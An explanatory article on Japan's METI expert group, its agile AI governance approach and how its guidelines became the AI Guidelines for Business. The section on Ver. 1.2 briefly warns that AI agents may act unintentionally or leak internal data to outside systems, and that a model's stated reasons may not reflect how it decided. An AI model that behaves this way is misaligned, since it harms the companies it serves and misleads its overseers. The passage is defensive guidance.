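# METI's expert group on implementing AI principles and Japan's agile AI governance

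## What was the expert group, and why did it advise against a general AI law?

The Expert Group on How AI Principles Should be Implemented (AI原則の実践の在り方に関する検討会) was a panel of legal scholars, company managers, researchers and consumer representatives that advised Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) on AI governance. A predecessor group with a slightly different name began the work in 2020. The main conclusion, which METI published in January 2021 and again that July, was that Japan did not need a general AI law at that point and should rely mainly on voluntary guidelines. METI then wrote such guidelines, and Japan kept to the voluntary approach until November 2026, when the government moved towards binding duties for providers of the most capable AI.

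### Principles without a method

By the middle of 2019 governments broadly agreed on what they wanted from AI. In March of that year the Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council, a Japanese government body, adopted the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI. There are seven, and none of them has legal force:

1. human-centric AI
2. education and literacy
3. privacy protection
4. security
5. fair competition
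6. fairness, accountability and transparency
7. innovation

The aim, in the Government of Japan's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, was an "AI-Ready Society", one able to use AI effectively and safely.

Two months later the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, published five principles, the first that several governments had agreed on together. In June the G20 leaders, including Japan's, adopted principles drawn from them. The OECD's list overlaps heavily with Japan's Social Principles, since both put people first and include fairness, transparency, security and accountability. The Japanese list has separate headings for education, privacy and fair competition, while the OECD's begins with inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being. METI's *AI Governance in Japan Ver. 1.1* (2021), the expert group's main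 report, treats both lists as goals of the same kind. It also interprets the Social Principles as a message to society at large, and above all to legislators and administrators. Under this interpretation, a company need not answer for all seven principles, and fair competition and innovation are chiefly the state's job.

This left companies with little to act on. Members of one industry association tried to turn the principles into in-house rules and concluded that they needed a practical guide to link the two. METI's *第 4回 AI社会実装アーキテクチャー検討会 議事概要* (2020) records the same problem at the predecessor group's December 2020 meeting, where a member said that even when a company writes its own AI rules, people on the ground wonder what the rules are good for.

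Governments can respond to such a gap with binding law or with soft law, meaning guidelines and standards that carry no legal penalty. They also have to choose how much detail to specify. Goal-based governance states the intended result and leaves the method to the company, whereas conventional rules prescribe conduct. METI's *第 2回 AI社会実装アーキテクチャー検討会 議事概要* (2020) records that a member asked what the term "goal-based governance" meant at the September 2020 meeting. The answer was that goals such as fairness are loosely defined, with no clear line between pass and fail, and that government and business monitor the results together and improve them gradually.

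The group also relied on the risk-based approach, which matches the strictness of measures to the size and likelihood of the harm. A member at the same meeting contrasted it with a hazard-based approach, which considers only the harm a thing could do, as one does with poison. The member said that AI would have to be kept out if it were judged that way. By 2021 nearly everyone in the debate accepted the risk-based approach, including the European Commission, the US government and industry on both sides of the Atlantic. But this agreement did not favour guidelines over law, because a binding law can also be risk-based, as was the AI regulation that the Commission proposed in April 2021.

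### The two groups and their reports

The group's mandate came from two government strategy papers, the AI Strategy 2019 (as revised in 2020) and the Integrated Innovation Strategy 2020. In them, the government asked ministries to work out a form of AI governance for Japan, with regulation, standardisation, guidelines and audits as possible elements. The result was to be "conducive to the competitiveness of Japanese industry and increased social acceptance". A general law was therefore formally an option, but industrial competitiveness was one of the criteria from the start.

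The expert group's predecessor, the Expert Group on Architecture for AI Principles to be Practiced, first met online on 30 June 2020. The agenda, METI's *第 1 回 AI 社会実装アーキテクチャー検討会* (2020), lists guest talks from the food maker Kewpie and the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a public research institute. It also lists a draft report, so the members were commenting on a text from the first meeting. After three more meetings, the group released its interim report, METI's *AI Governance in Japan Ver. 1.0* (2021), on 15 January 2021. The expert group proper, under its later name, took over the work in the fiscal year that began in April 2021 and published Ver. 1.1 on 9 July.

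The expert group had 19 members in 2021, according to METI's official list, *AI 原則の実践の在り方に関する検討会 委員名簿*. Toshiya Watanabe of the University of Tokyo chaired it. Five members were legal scholars or practising lawyers. Six came from business, including the IT services company NTT Data, Panasonic, Microsoft Japan and the AI developer PKSHA Technology. Two came from AIST, one of them from its standards office, one from the insurer Tokio Marine & Nichido, and one from the audit firm PwC Aarata. Two headed consumer organisations. The last was Satoshi Hara of Osaka University, who works on explainable AI, meaning methods for showing why a system produced a given output.

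METI added the consumer members because of public complaints. It took comments on Ver. 1.0 until 13 February 2021 and received 18, which it summarised and answered in *「我が国のAIガバナンスの在り方 ver. 1.0（AI社会実装アーキテクチャー検討会 中間報告書）」の意見募集に寄せられた御意見について* (2021). One comment was that consumers' real worry was discrimination through profiling, and that the group lacked their point of view. None of the 14 original members came from a consumer body. Another was a request for experts on discrimination and for members of minorities. METI replied that it had widened the membership. The five additional seats went to the two consumer representatives, the two people from AIST and the president of SoW Insight. Nobody on the list represented a minority organisation or a trade union, and nobody came from a hospital or a carmaker, although the report discusses both sectors.

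Other commenters wanted the group to keep its position. One valued a Japanese approach without binding rules because it might keep regulation-heavy governance from becoming the international trend. The Japan Electronics and Information Technology Industries Association (JEITA), a trade body, backed the rejection of a binding cross-sector law. The group also heard from American business. BSA's *Japan* (2021) records a submission from the software industry, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2021) sent comments jointly with the U.S.-Japan Business Council.

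Ver. 1.1 reached the same conclusion as Ver. 1.0. Its additions mostly concern the European Commission's proposal, published between the two versions, but it also changed a passage on cameras all over a city that watch the behaviour of unspecified people. Ver. 1.0 had said that "it may be necessary to impose restrictions" on them to protect privacy, even where the purpose was crime prevention. JEITA's *「我が国の AI ガバナンスの在り方 ver. 1.0（AI 社会実装アーキテクチャー検討会 中間報告書）」に関する意見* (2021) objected to the word "restrictions" and proposed saying instead that one should consider operating guidelines that respect privacy without hindering the social benefits of innovative technology. METI answered that it would take this up as a future task, yet Ver. 1.1, published the same day, used JEITA's wording almost unchanged. By contrast, a commenter who wanted the guidelines made binding was promised that the group would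 look into ways of making them more effective.

### The case against a general law

The report begins by sorting the tools of AI governance into four layers:

1. **Goals.** These are the AI principles themselves, and they do not depend on any particular technology.
2. **Horizontal intermediate rules.** "Horizontal" means that they apply across sectors. Guidelines, international standards and a general AI law would all sit here.
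3. **Rules for specific targets.** These cover one use (such as face recognition), one sector (such as cars) or the government's own use of AI.
4. **Monitoring and enforcement.** Somebody has to check what companies do and respond when things go wrong.

The first layer was more or less settled, so the dispute was about the second. Here the members borrowed from another METI panel, the Study Group on a New Governance Model in Society 5.0. That panel had argued that law cannot keep up with the speed and complexity of digital technology, and that detailed rules can hold back innovation while still missing new risks. Companies also hold much of the information a regulator would need. For these reasons, the members preferred setting goals to writing detailed rules.

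However, goals don't tell an engineering team how to put a word like "fairness" into practice, a problem the industry association had already run into. The members thought a guideline could fill this gap, provided that nobody treated it as a regulation, because a binding version would cause the harm to innovation that goals were supposed to avoid. The report therefore recommends a non-binding intermediate guideline.

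There were already two models for an AI guideline. Some guidelines explained the principles one at a time, as the European Commission's expert group did in its Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, a long series of questions under seven headings. Singapore's Model Framework instead arranged its advice around what a company does, such as internal governance or dealing with customers, and worked the principles into that. METI's *我が国のAIガバナンスの在り方 ver. 1.0* (2021), a set of summary slides, shows that the ministry's expert group wanted a guideline that fits easily into corporate governance.

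The expert group did not want a checklist. Companies feared that a list would become a de facto obligation even if it was labelled non-binding, and that inexperienced firms would feel bound to tick every item. A single list also suits some companies badly. A firm that sells an AI component to another business cannot control how the customer uses it, so it may have no way to answer questions about the component's effect on society at large. In Japan, different companies also usually provide the data, model and service for a single system.

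The members disagreed about this more than the report shows. At the October 2020 meeting, summarised in METI's *第 3回 AI社会実装アーキテクチャー検討会 議事概要* (2020), some argued for checklists matched to typical cases. One had heard companies ask for a non-binding check sheet, and another knew of firms that wanted a list so that they could follow it without thinking. The summary also mentions a report of large companies drawing up their own lists and imposing them on start-ups, which then put a lot of work into figuring out what evidence to supply. This weakens the case for the group's decision. If big customers impose private checklists anyway, the lack of an official one does not spare small firms the burden, and it may leave them with several incompatible lists. One public commenter argued that without concrete indicators, a company cannot know whether it has met the principles or even come closer to them.

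The report briefly discusses binding horizontal requirements for AI and says they are "deemed unnecessary at the moment", citing the opinions of industry and an effort to improve consumers' understanding of AI. If the question comes up again, it recommends that lawmakers weigh benefits along with risks, allow for the chance that better technology will remove some risks, and regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Its example is face recognition, where a single law would treat different uses alike. Face recognition on a phone keeps strangers out, and an owner who dislikes it can switch it off, but people walking through a city full of cameras have no such choice.

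The group left cars and health care to their own regulators for the same reason. Japan had already amended its road traffic and vehicle laws and set safety standards for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions. In medicine, the Medical Practitioners' Act reserves medical practice to doctors, and the health ministry had stated in 2018 that the doctor remains responsible for the final judgement when a program assists with diagnosis or treatment. These regulators had developed their ideas of safety over many years, and the members saw no reason to think that AI made those ideas obsolete. This is the most convincing part of the report because it points to existing rules and to regulators who enforced them. The argument does not apply to areas without such a regulator, such as hiring, where the report itself describes a law Illinois had passed on AI in video interviews.

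### How well the evidence supports it

Both grounds for doing without a general law are weak. The "opinions of industries" came largely from comments that companies and trade groups had sent to the European Commission in 2020, when it was choosing between soft law, voluntary labels and several kinds of binding requirement. These are the views of parties that would have had to follow the rules, and they concern a law for another continent. They are also more favourable to regulation than the Japanese conclusion suggests. By the report's own account, many commenters accepted binding rules for high-risk uses in theory and asked for a careful definition of scope, and commenters generally favoured rules on identifying people remotely by their faces or bodies. Nobody supported binding rules for all AI. But a law limited to high-risk uses across sectors is still a horizontal law, and the comments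 give a reason to draft such a law carefully but little reason to do without one.

The evidence on consumers is even thinner. It consists of a 2017 survey by Fujitsu Research Institute, in which the most common answer was that people had no specific image of AI yet, and figures from BEUC, the European consumer organisation. BEUC found that 21% of consumers had not heard of AI or did not know what it was used for, and that 43% felt they got too little information. From this and an analysis by Japan's Consumer Affairs Agency, the report turns to improving consumer literacy, which the agency was promoting with a handbook. But people who know little about AI and worry about it may still need legal protection. BEUC had criticised the Commission's plan to regulate only high-risk AI because it would leave too much out. METI's Ver. 1.1 mentions that criticism in an earlier chapter but does not return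 to it when it weighs a law. It concedes that literacy alone cannot solve the problem, since consumers depend on companies to inform them, and takes this as a reason for a guideline, though it is equally a reason for a duty to disclose. Two consumer representatives had joined the group by Ver. 1.1, but the passage on consumers hardly changed between the versions.

Members raised fundamental rights early on, but the topic later received less attention. In September 2020 a member said that Japan as a whole had not discussed where human rights risks belonged, and that a higher-level body might have to settle this before the group could go further. Someone at that meeting also said that matters of life or basic rights call for a different way of thinking. The final report lists unfair outcomes as a risk in a footnote, but its passage on binding requirements mentions privacy and not discrimination.

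The report also relies partly on the character of Japanese companies. It cites an article by Simon Deakin, a Cambridge scholar of corporate governance, for the idea that companies that value their ties to employees and society are better placed to handle AI risks than European and American ones. That may be right, but it is only one article, and the idea applies to the companies that least need a law.

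Better arguments were available, and some are in the report. In mid-2021 no government had adopted a binding AI law covering all sectors, so there was no experience to learn from. Fourteen EU member states had called for soft law in 2020. Countries could not agree on how to classify risk. The European Commission had first proposed two classes and then four, while a German government commission had five. Waiting had some value in these conditions. METI defended the conclusion on similar grounds in January 2022, saying in *「AI 原則実践のためのガバナンス・ガイドライン ver. 1.0」の意見募集に寄せられた御意見について* (2022) that AI was still developing and that its risks varied with use and design.

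The expert group's advice against a general AI law was provisional. The members wrote that governance should rest mainly on soft law "at least at this moment" and "except for some specific areas", and that discussion had to continue because it had only just begun worldwide. They also acknowledged that companies might lack a reason to follow a voluntary guideline and that nobody would closely check whether they did.

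A footnote on the first page of the introduction limits it further by defining "AI" as "weak AI", meaning systems built for particular tasks, and above all machine learning. That was a sensible description of what companies were using in 2021. A timeline of Japanese policy from CSIS (2025), the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, places the report in a phase called "From Principle to Practice", before the boom in generative AI. This timing matters because the preference for sector regulators depends on being able to sort AI by its purpose and by how serious a failure would be, which members had proposed at the first meeting, according to METI's *第１回 AI社会実装アーキテクチャー検討会 議事概要* (2020). A model that drafts contracts, writes software and answers medical questions has no single use to sort it by, and no one sector's regulator is responsible for the company that trains it.

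## How does agile governance work, and what do the guidelines ask of a company?

The expert group took its preference for goals over detailed rules from METI's Study Group on New Governance Models in Society 5.0, which the ministry set up in 2019. "Society 5.0" is the Japanese government's name for a society that closely links the physical world with cyberspace, through sensors, networks and AI, to raise growth and solve social problems. The numbering starts with hunter-gatherer society as 1.0 and reaches the information society at 4.0. Between 2020 and 2022 the study group produced three reports on how to govern Society 5.0. It called its approach agile governance, and METI based its guidelines for companies on it.

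### Why the study group wanted to redesign law

METI (2020) published the first report, *Governance Innovation: Redesigning Law and Architecture for Society 5.0*, on 13 July. The economist Noriyuki Yanagawa of the University of Tokyo chaired the group, and most of the other members were legal scholars, lawyers or business people. One of them, the chief executive of PKSHA Technology, also sat on the expert group.

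The report starts with how regulation usually works. A legislature writes detailed rules, an authority inspects companies from time to time, and agencies or courts punish violations. This suits a society where technology changes slowly, people collect the data and make the decisions, and business stays inside national borders. With AI and connected devices, rules lag behind the technology, inspectors cannot keep up with the data, and after an accident there may be no person whose decision caused it.

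Yanagawa acknowledges in the preface that bank regulators have long faced the same lack of information. But software now controls much of what companies do, and somebody has to translate laws written in ordinary language into code, which only the companies can do at present. Yanagawa adds that nobody can reliably predict what a machine-learning system will decide. This partly weakens the case for relying on companies, because their knowledge is less useful if they can't predict what their own systems will do. The study group recognized this problem and wanted companies to have a reason to cooperate after an accident as well as to prevent one.

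The group proposed laws that set only goals, such as safety or privacy. Businesses, users, engineers and academics would together write non-binding guidelines and standards on how to reach those goals. Regulators would review the laws, guidelines and standards often, partly using evidence from Japan's regulatory sandbox, a scheme for trying out new technology with limited participants for a limited time. The group acknowledged that goal-based laws give officials wide discretion, so companies may not know what is prohibited, and that small firms without specialists may struggle to show that they comply.

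In this design, the goals are legally binding and only the advice on reaching them is voluntary. METI's approach to AI was softer because neither its goals, the Social Principles, nor its guidelines are legally binding. Existing laws on matters such as privacy still applied.

Companies would also do most of the monitoring. They would check their own systems, with real-time data where possible, and explain the results to regulators, markets and the public. Japan's Corporate Governance Code already told listed companies to "comply or explain", meaning that they follow a principle or say why they don't. The study group wanted "comply and explain", under which a company that meets a goal must still show how. The type of check would depend on the risk, from a self-check up to an external audit, and the law could make disclosure or audits compulsory for important matters.

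### Penalties and liability

The study group never meant agile governance to be voluntary guidance alone. In the second report, *Governance Innovation Ver. 2*, METI (2021) accepted that persuading companies of their role and leaving the rest to them would not always be enough. The proposals included:

- fines based on a company's turnover
- compulsory certification for some operations, which a company would lose on conviction
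- wider use of rules that punish a company along with the employee who broke the law
- rewards for whistleblowers in certain areas.

According to a footnote, companies will spend properly on prevention if the likely penalty could threaten their survival. A company that found its own wrongdoing, reported it, cooperated with investigators and took effective steps to prevent a repeat would receive a much lighter penalty or none.

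The group wanted to treat accidents caused by AI similarly. In the first report, METI suggested deferred prosecution agreements and expert committees to investigate serious cases. These agreements let a company escape criminal punishment if it took adequate precautions, cooperates with the investigation and promises to improve the product where necessary. The group acknowledged that this would require changes to Japan's criminal law. Victims would need separate help, since Japanese civil law generally makes them prove negligence, and it may be unclear who was negligent when an AI system made the decision. For systems that could badly injure someone, such as self-driving cars, the group proposed insurance or a similar way of spreading the cost across society.

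These proposals offer leniency in return for openness, but a company has little reason to accept unless staying silent could leave it worse off. The expert group's guidelines include no penalties, so they adopt the flexible part of the study group's design without the part that would have given reluctant companies a reason to take it seriously.

### The two loops

The model took the name "agile governance" in the second report. Two METI officials presented the draft to a study group of the Japan Deep Learning Association on 18 February 2021 (JDLA, 2021), and METI released the final version on 30 July. The name comes from agile software development, in which programmers work in short rounds, usually of a week to a month, because they expect the requirements to change. A governance cycle generally takes longer and involves more people, including those the system affects.

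A company begins by analysing its conditions and risks, and then sets goals. After that there are two loops:

- **The inner loop** corrects the management system. The company designs the technology, organisation and internal rules that should achieve its goals, puts them into operation and evaluates the results. If it has missed a goal, it changes the design.
- **The outer loop** re-examines the goals. The company checks whether the law, the technology, the market or public attitudes have changed, and decides whether its goals still make sense.

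METI points out that the inner loop is close to "plan, do, check, act", a standard method of business improvement. Agile governance adds the outer loop and a duty to explain the whole process to outsiders. The outer loop matters because a company can keep meeting an outdated target, and an evaluation against that target won't reveal the problem.

The study group wanted governments to apply the same cycle to their laws. In Governance Matters' interview *Governance for Society 5.0*, Hiroki Habuka, the METI official who led the work on the first report, argued that Japan needed innovation in governance as well as in technology. According to the second report, however, courts find it harder to review rules that keep changing, so the group wanted authorities to publish their policies and procedures more actively than before.

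The third report, *Agile Governance Update*, followed in August 2022. METI (2022) explained that many readers had asked for a commentary on the first two reports. According to METI's slides, *GOVERNANCE INNOVATION 報告書の概要* (2022), it gives an overall picture of agile governance and more concrete proposals on how to practise the cycle and what incentives to offer. It came too late to shape the guidelines for companies, which had reached their last version that January.

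### The guidelines and their action targets

A working group chaired by Naoto Ikegai, a legal scholar at Hitotsubashi University, drew up the guidelines under the expert group. METI published Ver. 1.0 of the *Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles* on 9 July 2021, three weeks before the final text of the report that defines agile governance. After a public consultation from July to September, it issued Ver. 1.1 on 28 January 2022. Ver. 1.1 kept the same structure and table of contents. In one substantive change, it added the words "as a business" to the definitions of the companies covered, which makes it clearer that the guidelines concern commercial activity.

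The guidelines cover three kinds of company. Developers build AI systems, operators run them and bear some responsibility for how they perform, and data providers supply the data for training. One firm can have several of these roles, while a person or business that only uses a system has none. The guidelines define "AI" as machine learning, but METI also recommends applying them to other software that could replace human decisions in ways its users cannot easily see.

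The guidelines have no legal force, and a company that follows them may still be breaking the law. METI hoped that businesses would refer to them when dealing with one another. The guidelines contain 21 action targets, which are general steps for every company whose AI could do a certain amount of harm. The examples and sample questions that accompany the targets are optional. The working group combined general targets with optional material to try to give practical help without writing the checklist that the expert group had rejected.

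| Heading | Action targets | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions and risks analysis | 1-1 to 1-3 | Find out what good and harm its AI could do, whether the public accepts such uses, and how ready the company is to handle them |
| Goal setting | 2-1 | Consider setting AI governance goals, such as an AI policy |
| System design | 3-1 to 3-4 | Compare each AI system with the goals and deal with any gap, train staff, share information with other companies, and prepare for incidents |
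| Implementation | 4-1 to 4-3 | Keep records of the management system and of each AI system in use, and consider publishing information about its governance |
| Evaluation | 5-1 and 5-2 | Have independent people check the management system, and consider asking outsiders for their views |
| Re-analysis of conditions and risks | 6-1 | Repeat the first three targets when the time is right |

Most of the practical work comes under target 3-1, gap analysis. The company compares an AI system with its governance goals, works out what harm any gap could cause, and judges whether that harm is acceptable given its severity, scope and frequency. If it isn't, the company has to reconsider how it develops or operates the system. Somebody from outside the project should take part in the analysis. METI adds that a gap alone is not a good reason to stop development, since the analysis is only a starting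 point for improvement.

A company may decline four of the targets if it is ready to explain why. If it judges the possible harm to be minor, it may skip assessing its own readiness (1-3) or setting governance goals (2-1). It may also decide, after considering the matter, to disclose nothing (4-3) or to seek no outside opinions (5-2), even if the possible harm is not minor. This resembles "comply or explain" but is weaker, because the company does not have to publish its explanation and no authority will ask for it.

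### A worked example: fairness in lending

An appendix to the guidelines lists sample questions for gap analysis, including several on fairness. The following case and its figures are invented, but the steps follow the action targets and those questions. A lender hires a developer to build a system that screens loan applications.

1. **Conditions and risks.** The two companies look for past incidents with similar systems. They also check whether any group of likely applicants already faces discrimination, and whether such systems have made it worse. They find that lending software has disadvantaged women. The lender decides that the possible harm is not minor, so it must also assess its own readiness, and it finds that few of its staff understand machine learning.
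2. **Goals.** The lender has no AI policy and adopts the Social Principles as its goals, which target 2-1 allows. These call for fairness without defining it, so the developer has to choose a measure and an acceptable range. The companies agree that approval rates for men and women with similar finances should differ by no more than five percentage points.
3. **Design and gap analysis.** The developer tests a first version trained on old lending decisions. It approves 70% of the men and 58% of the women, a difference of 12 points. The developer also changes the applicant's sex in the test data, leaves everything else alone, and sees how far the result moves. A review that includes staff from outside the project judges the gap unacceptable. The developer replaces the training data, even though the new set reflects past lending less faithfully, and brings the difference down to four points.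 It also adds a warning for results outside the agreed range.
4. **Operation.** The lender makes sure its staff know what the warning means, tells applicants that it uses AI, and gives them somewhere to complain. It keeps a log of inputs and outputs, so that it can see when applicants no longer resemble the people in the training data.
5. **Evaluation.** The lender's internal auditors discover that loan officers have been ignoring the warning. The lender changes its procedure so that a second person must review those cases. This is the inner loop, and the five-point limit stays as it was.
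6. **Re-analysis.** A year later, foreign residents complain publicly about another lender's software. The lender had never compared approval rates by nationality. It adds that comparison to its goals, which is the outer loop, and begins a new gap analysis.

The guidelines let companies choose the measure in the second step, and much of what follows depends on that choice. For example, in research that METI cites, Fujitsu studied AI loan screening in Japan, the United States and Britain, and found that results differed depending on what counted as fair in each country. METI concluded that Japanese companies should publicise their work on fairness so that international standards would take Japanese practice into account.

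The company examples in the guidelines are hypothetical, although METI's staff interviewed about twenty companies and organisations while preparing them. One was Hitachi, which had published its own principles for the ethical use of AI in February 2021. METI names some real firms in short background notes. The energy company ENEOS, for example, divides digital training for all its employees into four subjects and uses the Japan Deep Learning Association's exam, which covers AI technology and ethics, in one of them. Target 3-2 recommends this kind of training, but it is a small part of the cycle. METI does not follow any real company through all six headings, so the guidelines contain no evidence that a firm had completed the cycle or that doing so had reduced harm.

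### Can a company pass with weak goals?

A company that measures its AI against its own goals can narrow the gap by lowering the goals. If the lender had allowed a difference of 15 points, its first version would have passed, and it could have completed every later step without changing anything for the applicants.

Several of the guidelines' targets offer some protection. A company should base its goals on the Social Principles, have people independent of its management system check that system, and consider consulting consumers, experts, non-governmental organisations and labour unions. Disclosure lets investors and customers compare companies, and the outer loop is meant for questioning the goals themselves.

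Under target 5-1, independent reviewers assess whether the management system achieves the company's goals, but they need not assess the goals themselves. They can also be employees of the company. In one example, a small developer uses reviewers from the development department who are not directly involved in the management system, though it admits that colleagues may go easy on one another. These reviewers report to an auditor under the company's AI governance officer.

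A company can easily avoid consultation. In another of METI's examples, a developer whose customers use its AI only in their own operations sees no direct link to problems such as discrimination, and so no need to hear from consumers or ethics experts. That reasoning makes sense for a system that forecasts sales. Software that ranks job applicants is also used only in the customer's own operations, but it could discriminate against the applicants.

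Disclosure works only if somebody pays attention to it. Companies told METI's staff that European institutional investors had begun to ask about AI governance, which put some pressure on listed firms. But investors mainly want to know whether a company will grow, and a small unlisted developer may never hear from them. The study group's answer to companies that did only the minimum was a penalty large enough to worry them. Under the guidelines, a rejected loan applicant cannot require the lender to reveal its goals, explain them or let anyone else check them.

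## What became of the group's work in Japan and abroad?

METI's Governance Guidelines lasted a little over two years as a separate document. In April 2024, METI and the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) merged them with two older sets of MIC guidelines to form the AI Guidelines for Business, which are also voluntary. The new guidelines still recommend agile governance to every company that works with AI, and the ministries have revised them three times. There is much less evidence that agile governance has influenced rules outside Japan.

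### Why three sets of guidelines became one

MIC began working on AI before METI's expert group existed. In April 2016 Japan proposed principles for AI research and development at a meeting of G7 ministers in Takamatsu, and in July 2017 a MIC panel set out such principles in the AI R&D Guidelines. These were officially titled a draft "for International Discussions", so MIC was writing for other governments as well as for companies. The same panel followed with the AI Utilization Guidelines in August 2019. According to a diagram in MIC and METI's *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.1* (2025), MIC's two sets of guidelines consisted of principles with explanations, while METI's guidelines contained action targets and hypothetical examples of how to meet them.

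By 2022 a company that both built and used AI had to consult three official documents from two ministries, all written before the boom in generative AI. In May 2023 the AI Strategy Council, which advises the government, published an issues paper. The METI official 飯野 (2024) summarises its message in *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について* as promoting AI while putting up "guardrails" against the risks. MIC and METI then updated the three documents and combined them into one for companies to use.

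The ministries released a draft in December 2023 and took comments from 20 January to 19 February 2024. On 19 April they reported Ver. 1.0 to the AI Strategy Council and published it, according to MIC and METI's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.0版）概要* (2024). METI and MIC counted 441 comments on the draft from 47 organisations and 3,506 from individuals, compared with 18 comments on the expert group's interim report in 2021. Many of the organisations represented publishers, broadcasters, record companies and other copyright holders. The Osaka federation of the Buraku Liberation League, which campaigns against discrimination towards descendants of outcaste communities, also commented.

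Some guidelines stayed separate. METI published contract guidelines for AI and data in June 2018, and an appendix to the merged text explains how to read them now that companies often buy general-purpose AI services instead of commissioning their own systems. METI added a contract checklist in February 2025. The merged text includes AIST's guidelines on the quality of machine learning, which reached their fourth edition in December 2023, only as a reference. Both sets of guidelines deal with narrower questions than governance, such as who may use a trained model or whether it is good enough for a product. A company may therefore still need several documents for one project.

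### What survived and what changed

| | Governance Guidelines (2022) | AI Guidelines for Business |
|---|---|---|
| Agile cycle | Structure of the whole document | Part 2 E of the main text |
| Action targets and invented examples | Main content | Appendix 2, with the same numbering |
| Principles | Social Principles, as a basis for a company's goals | Ten common guiding principles |
| Roles | Developer, operator, data provider | Developer, provider, business user |
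| Real organisations | Short background notes | Longer accounts of how they govern AI |
| Checklist | None, only sample questions | Appendix 7 |
| Most advanced AI | No separate guidance | Part 2 D, which comes from G7 texts |

The preface repeats the expert group's case for setting goals through soft law, and Part 2 E recommends the group's agile cycle to companies. The ministries call their text a "living document" and promise to keep updating it in the spirit of agile governance.

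MIC and METI's *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Appendix Ver1.1"* (2025) states that the advice in Appendix 2 is based on METI's Governance Guidelines, with additions from other guidelines and international standards. MIC and METI appear to have deleted a footnote crediting METI's text from Part 2 E in *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (2026), although the preface still names it.

The ten common guiding principles are the largest addition. Seven apply to each company's own work: human-centric AI, safety, fairness, privacy, security, transparency and accountability. The other three are education, fair competition and innovation, which companies are expected to pursue with the rest of society. This division fits the expert group's view that a company need not be responsible for every one of the Social Principles.

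The principles also make it a little harder for a company to pass with weak goals. Under the accountability principle, companies should now regularly explain to the people affected how they follow the common principles and how far any risk prevents them from doing so. According to a footnote, it is also "desirable" to respond properly to people who ask for information after being harmed by an AI system's evaluation. A rejected loan applicant could cite that footnote but couldn't force the lender to answer. The principles also don't specify how large a difference in approval rates would be unfair.

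The guidelines do not include the penalties proposed by METI's study group on Society 5.0. The main text warns that a company may lose business if society finds its efforts inadequate. Since Ver. 1.1, the appendix has also noted that managers may be held responsible for poor oversight of AI.

The new roles cover companies that only use AI, which the Governance Guidelines had left out. A provider builds AI into a product or service, and a business user uses it at work. The two share the old operator's duties, which MIC and METI's *AI Guidelines for Business Appendix Ver1.1* (2025) divides according to who owns the system. A lender that buys and runs loan-screening software is a business user responsible for operating it. If the lender subscribes to an online service instead, the provider operates the system.

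The draft AI Guidelines for Business no longer cover data providers. MIC and METI's *(Draft) AI Guidelines for Business Appendix* (2024) explains that guidance is extremely hard to apply to sources nobody can control, so the duty of care falls on whoever uses the data. This makes sense for text collected from the web, but it is less convincing for firms that sell labelled training data, which are easy to identify and which METI had covered in 2022. For such firms, the draft relies on contracts.

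The most surprising addition is a checklist, because the expert group had refused to write one. Appendix 7 contains one checklist for all companies and another for those involved with advanced AI, plus a worksheet for planning specific steps. The ministries expect each company to adapt the list, and they say nobody has to carry out everything in the appendices. That may keep the list from becoming an obligation in practice, but a large customer can still send the official list to a small supplier and ask it to tick every box.

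Appendix 2 also partly fills a gap in METI's evidence. In Ver. 1.1, eight companies and the city of Kobe describe how they govern AI. NTT Data, for example, has an AI governance office, contact points across its group and a two-step risk check. Kobe has passed an AI ordinance and assesses its own uses of AI against ten risk items. These accounts show that organisations have set up such procedures, but they are self-reported and don't measure whether the procedures reduced harm.

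### Who looks after the guidelines

METI now works through a Study Group on the AI Guidelines for Business, which helped draft Ver. 1.0 of the guidelines, published in April 2024. The expert group finished its last guidelines in January 2022, so the change came between those dates, most likely in 2023, when the merger began.

Toshiya Watanabe, who chaired the expert group, was still chair in March 2026. METI's *第9回 AI事業者ガイドライン検討会 委員名簿* lists 16 members, including Watanabe and Naoto Ikegai, whose working group drew up the Governance Guidelines. AIST, SoW Insight and two consumer organisations are also represented, as they were in 2021. Newer members include the head of the AI developer Preferred Networks and a manager from Weights & Biases, which makes tools for training models.

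MIC has its own panel, the AI Governance Study Group, whose parent body approves important changes. The two ministries divide the work by topic. For Ver. 1.2, MIC's panel covered new technology and risks, while METI's group covered the definitions of roles and technical terms. Both worked to make the text easier to use.

The Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public body, supports METI's side. It houses Japan's AI Safety Institute, founded in February 2024, which studies how to evaluate AI and forms part of the study group's secretariat. The consulting firm PwC works for both ministries, according to MIC's *令和７年度の活動について* (2026).

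### Three revisions in two years

**Ver. 1.01 (22 November 2024).** METI describes this as a routine update to keep the text current.

**Ver. 1.1** was the first substantial revision. The law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2025) dates it to 28 March 2025, while the English translation is dated 4 April. The ministries added risks such as over-reliance on AI, job losses and the concentration of data and profits in a few hands. They also sorted all the risks into two groups. Technical risks arise when a model is trained, when it produces output or when people need to respond afterwards. Social risks concern ethics and law, the economy, the information environment and the natural environment. For each risk, a table lists the relevant guiding principles and suggested countermeasures.

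Ver. 1.1 also covers contracts in more detail. Companies had told the ministries that it was unclear who would be liable after an accident, and some had hesitated to adopt AI or given up on it. The ministries advise them to share the risk by agreement and to consider insurance. This leaves each company to make its own arrangements, unlike the cost-sharing that the study group on Society 5.0 proposed.

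In **Ver. 1.2** (31 March 2026), the ministries define an AI agent as a system that perceives its environment and acts autonomously to achieve a specific goal, and "physical AI" as AI that senses and acts in the physical world, as a robot does. In its list of changes from earlier that month, METI warns that an agent may do something nobody intended or send the contents of an internal database to an outside system, and that it has more connections for an attacker to exploit.

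The advice depends on the company's role:

- **Developers** should limit the data an agent handles and check that nobody has tampered with the model. They should also remember that when a language model gives a reason for a decision, it is producing a plausible explanation and not revealing how it decided.
- **Providers** should restrict the tools an agent can use, give it only the permissions it needs, and build in a point where a human decides.
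- **Business users** should check the agent's activity log regularly and leave the decision to a person where a mistake could do serious harm.

Ver. 1.2 also extends the developer's responsibility beyond initial training to maintaining and improving a model's performance after release through post-training, which means further adjusting a trained model. Examples include fine-tuning it for a particular task, retraining it on new data and using human feedback to align its behaviour with what people want. Developers handle this alignment training, while providers handle safeguards such as filters and carefully written instructions to the model.

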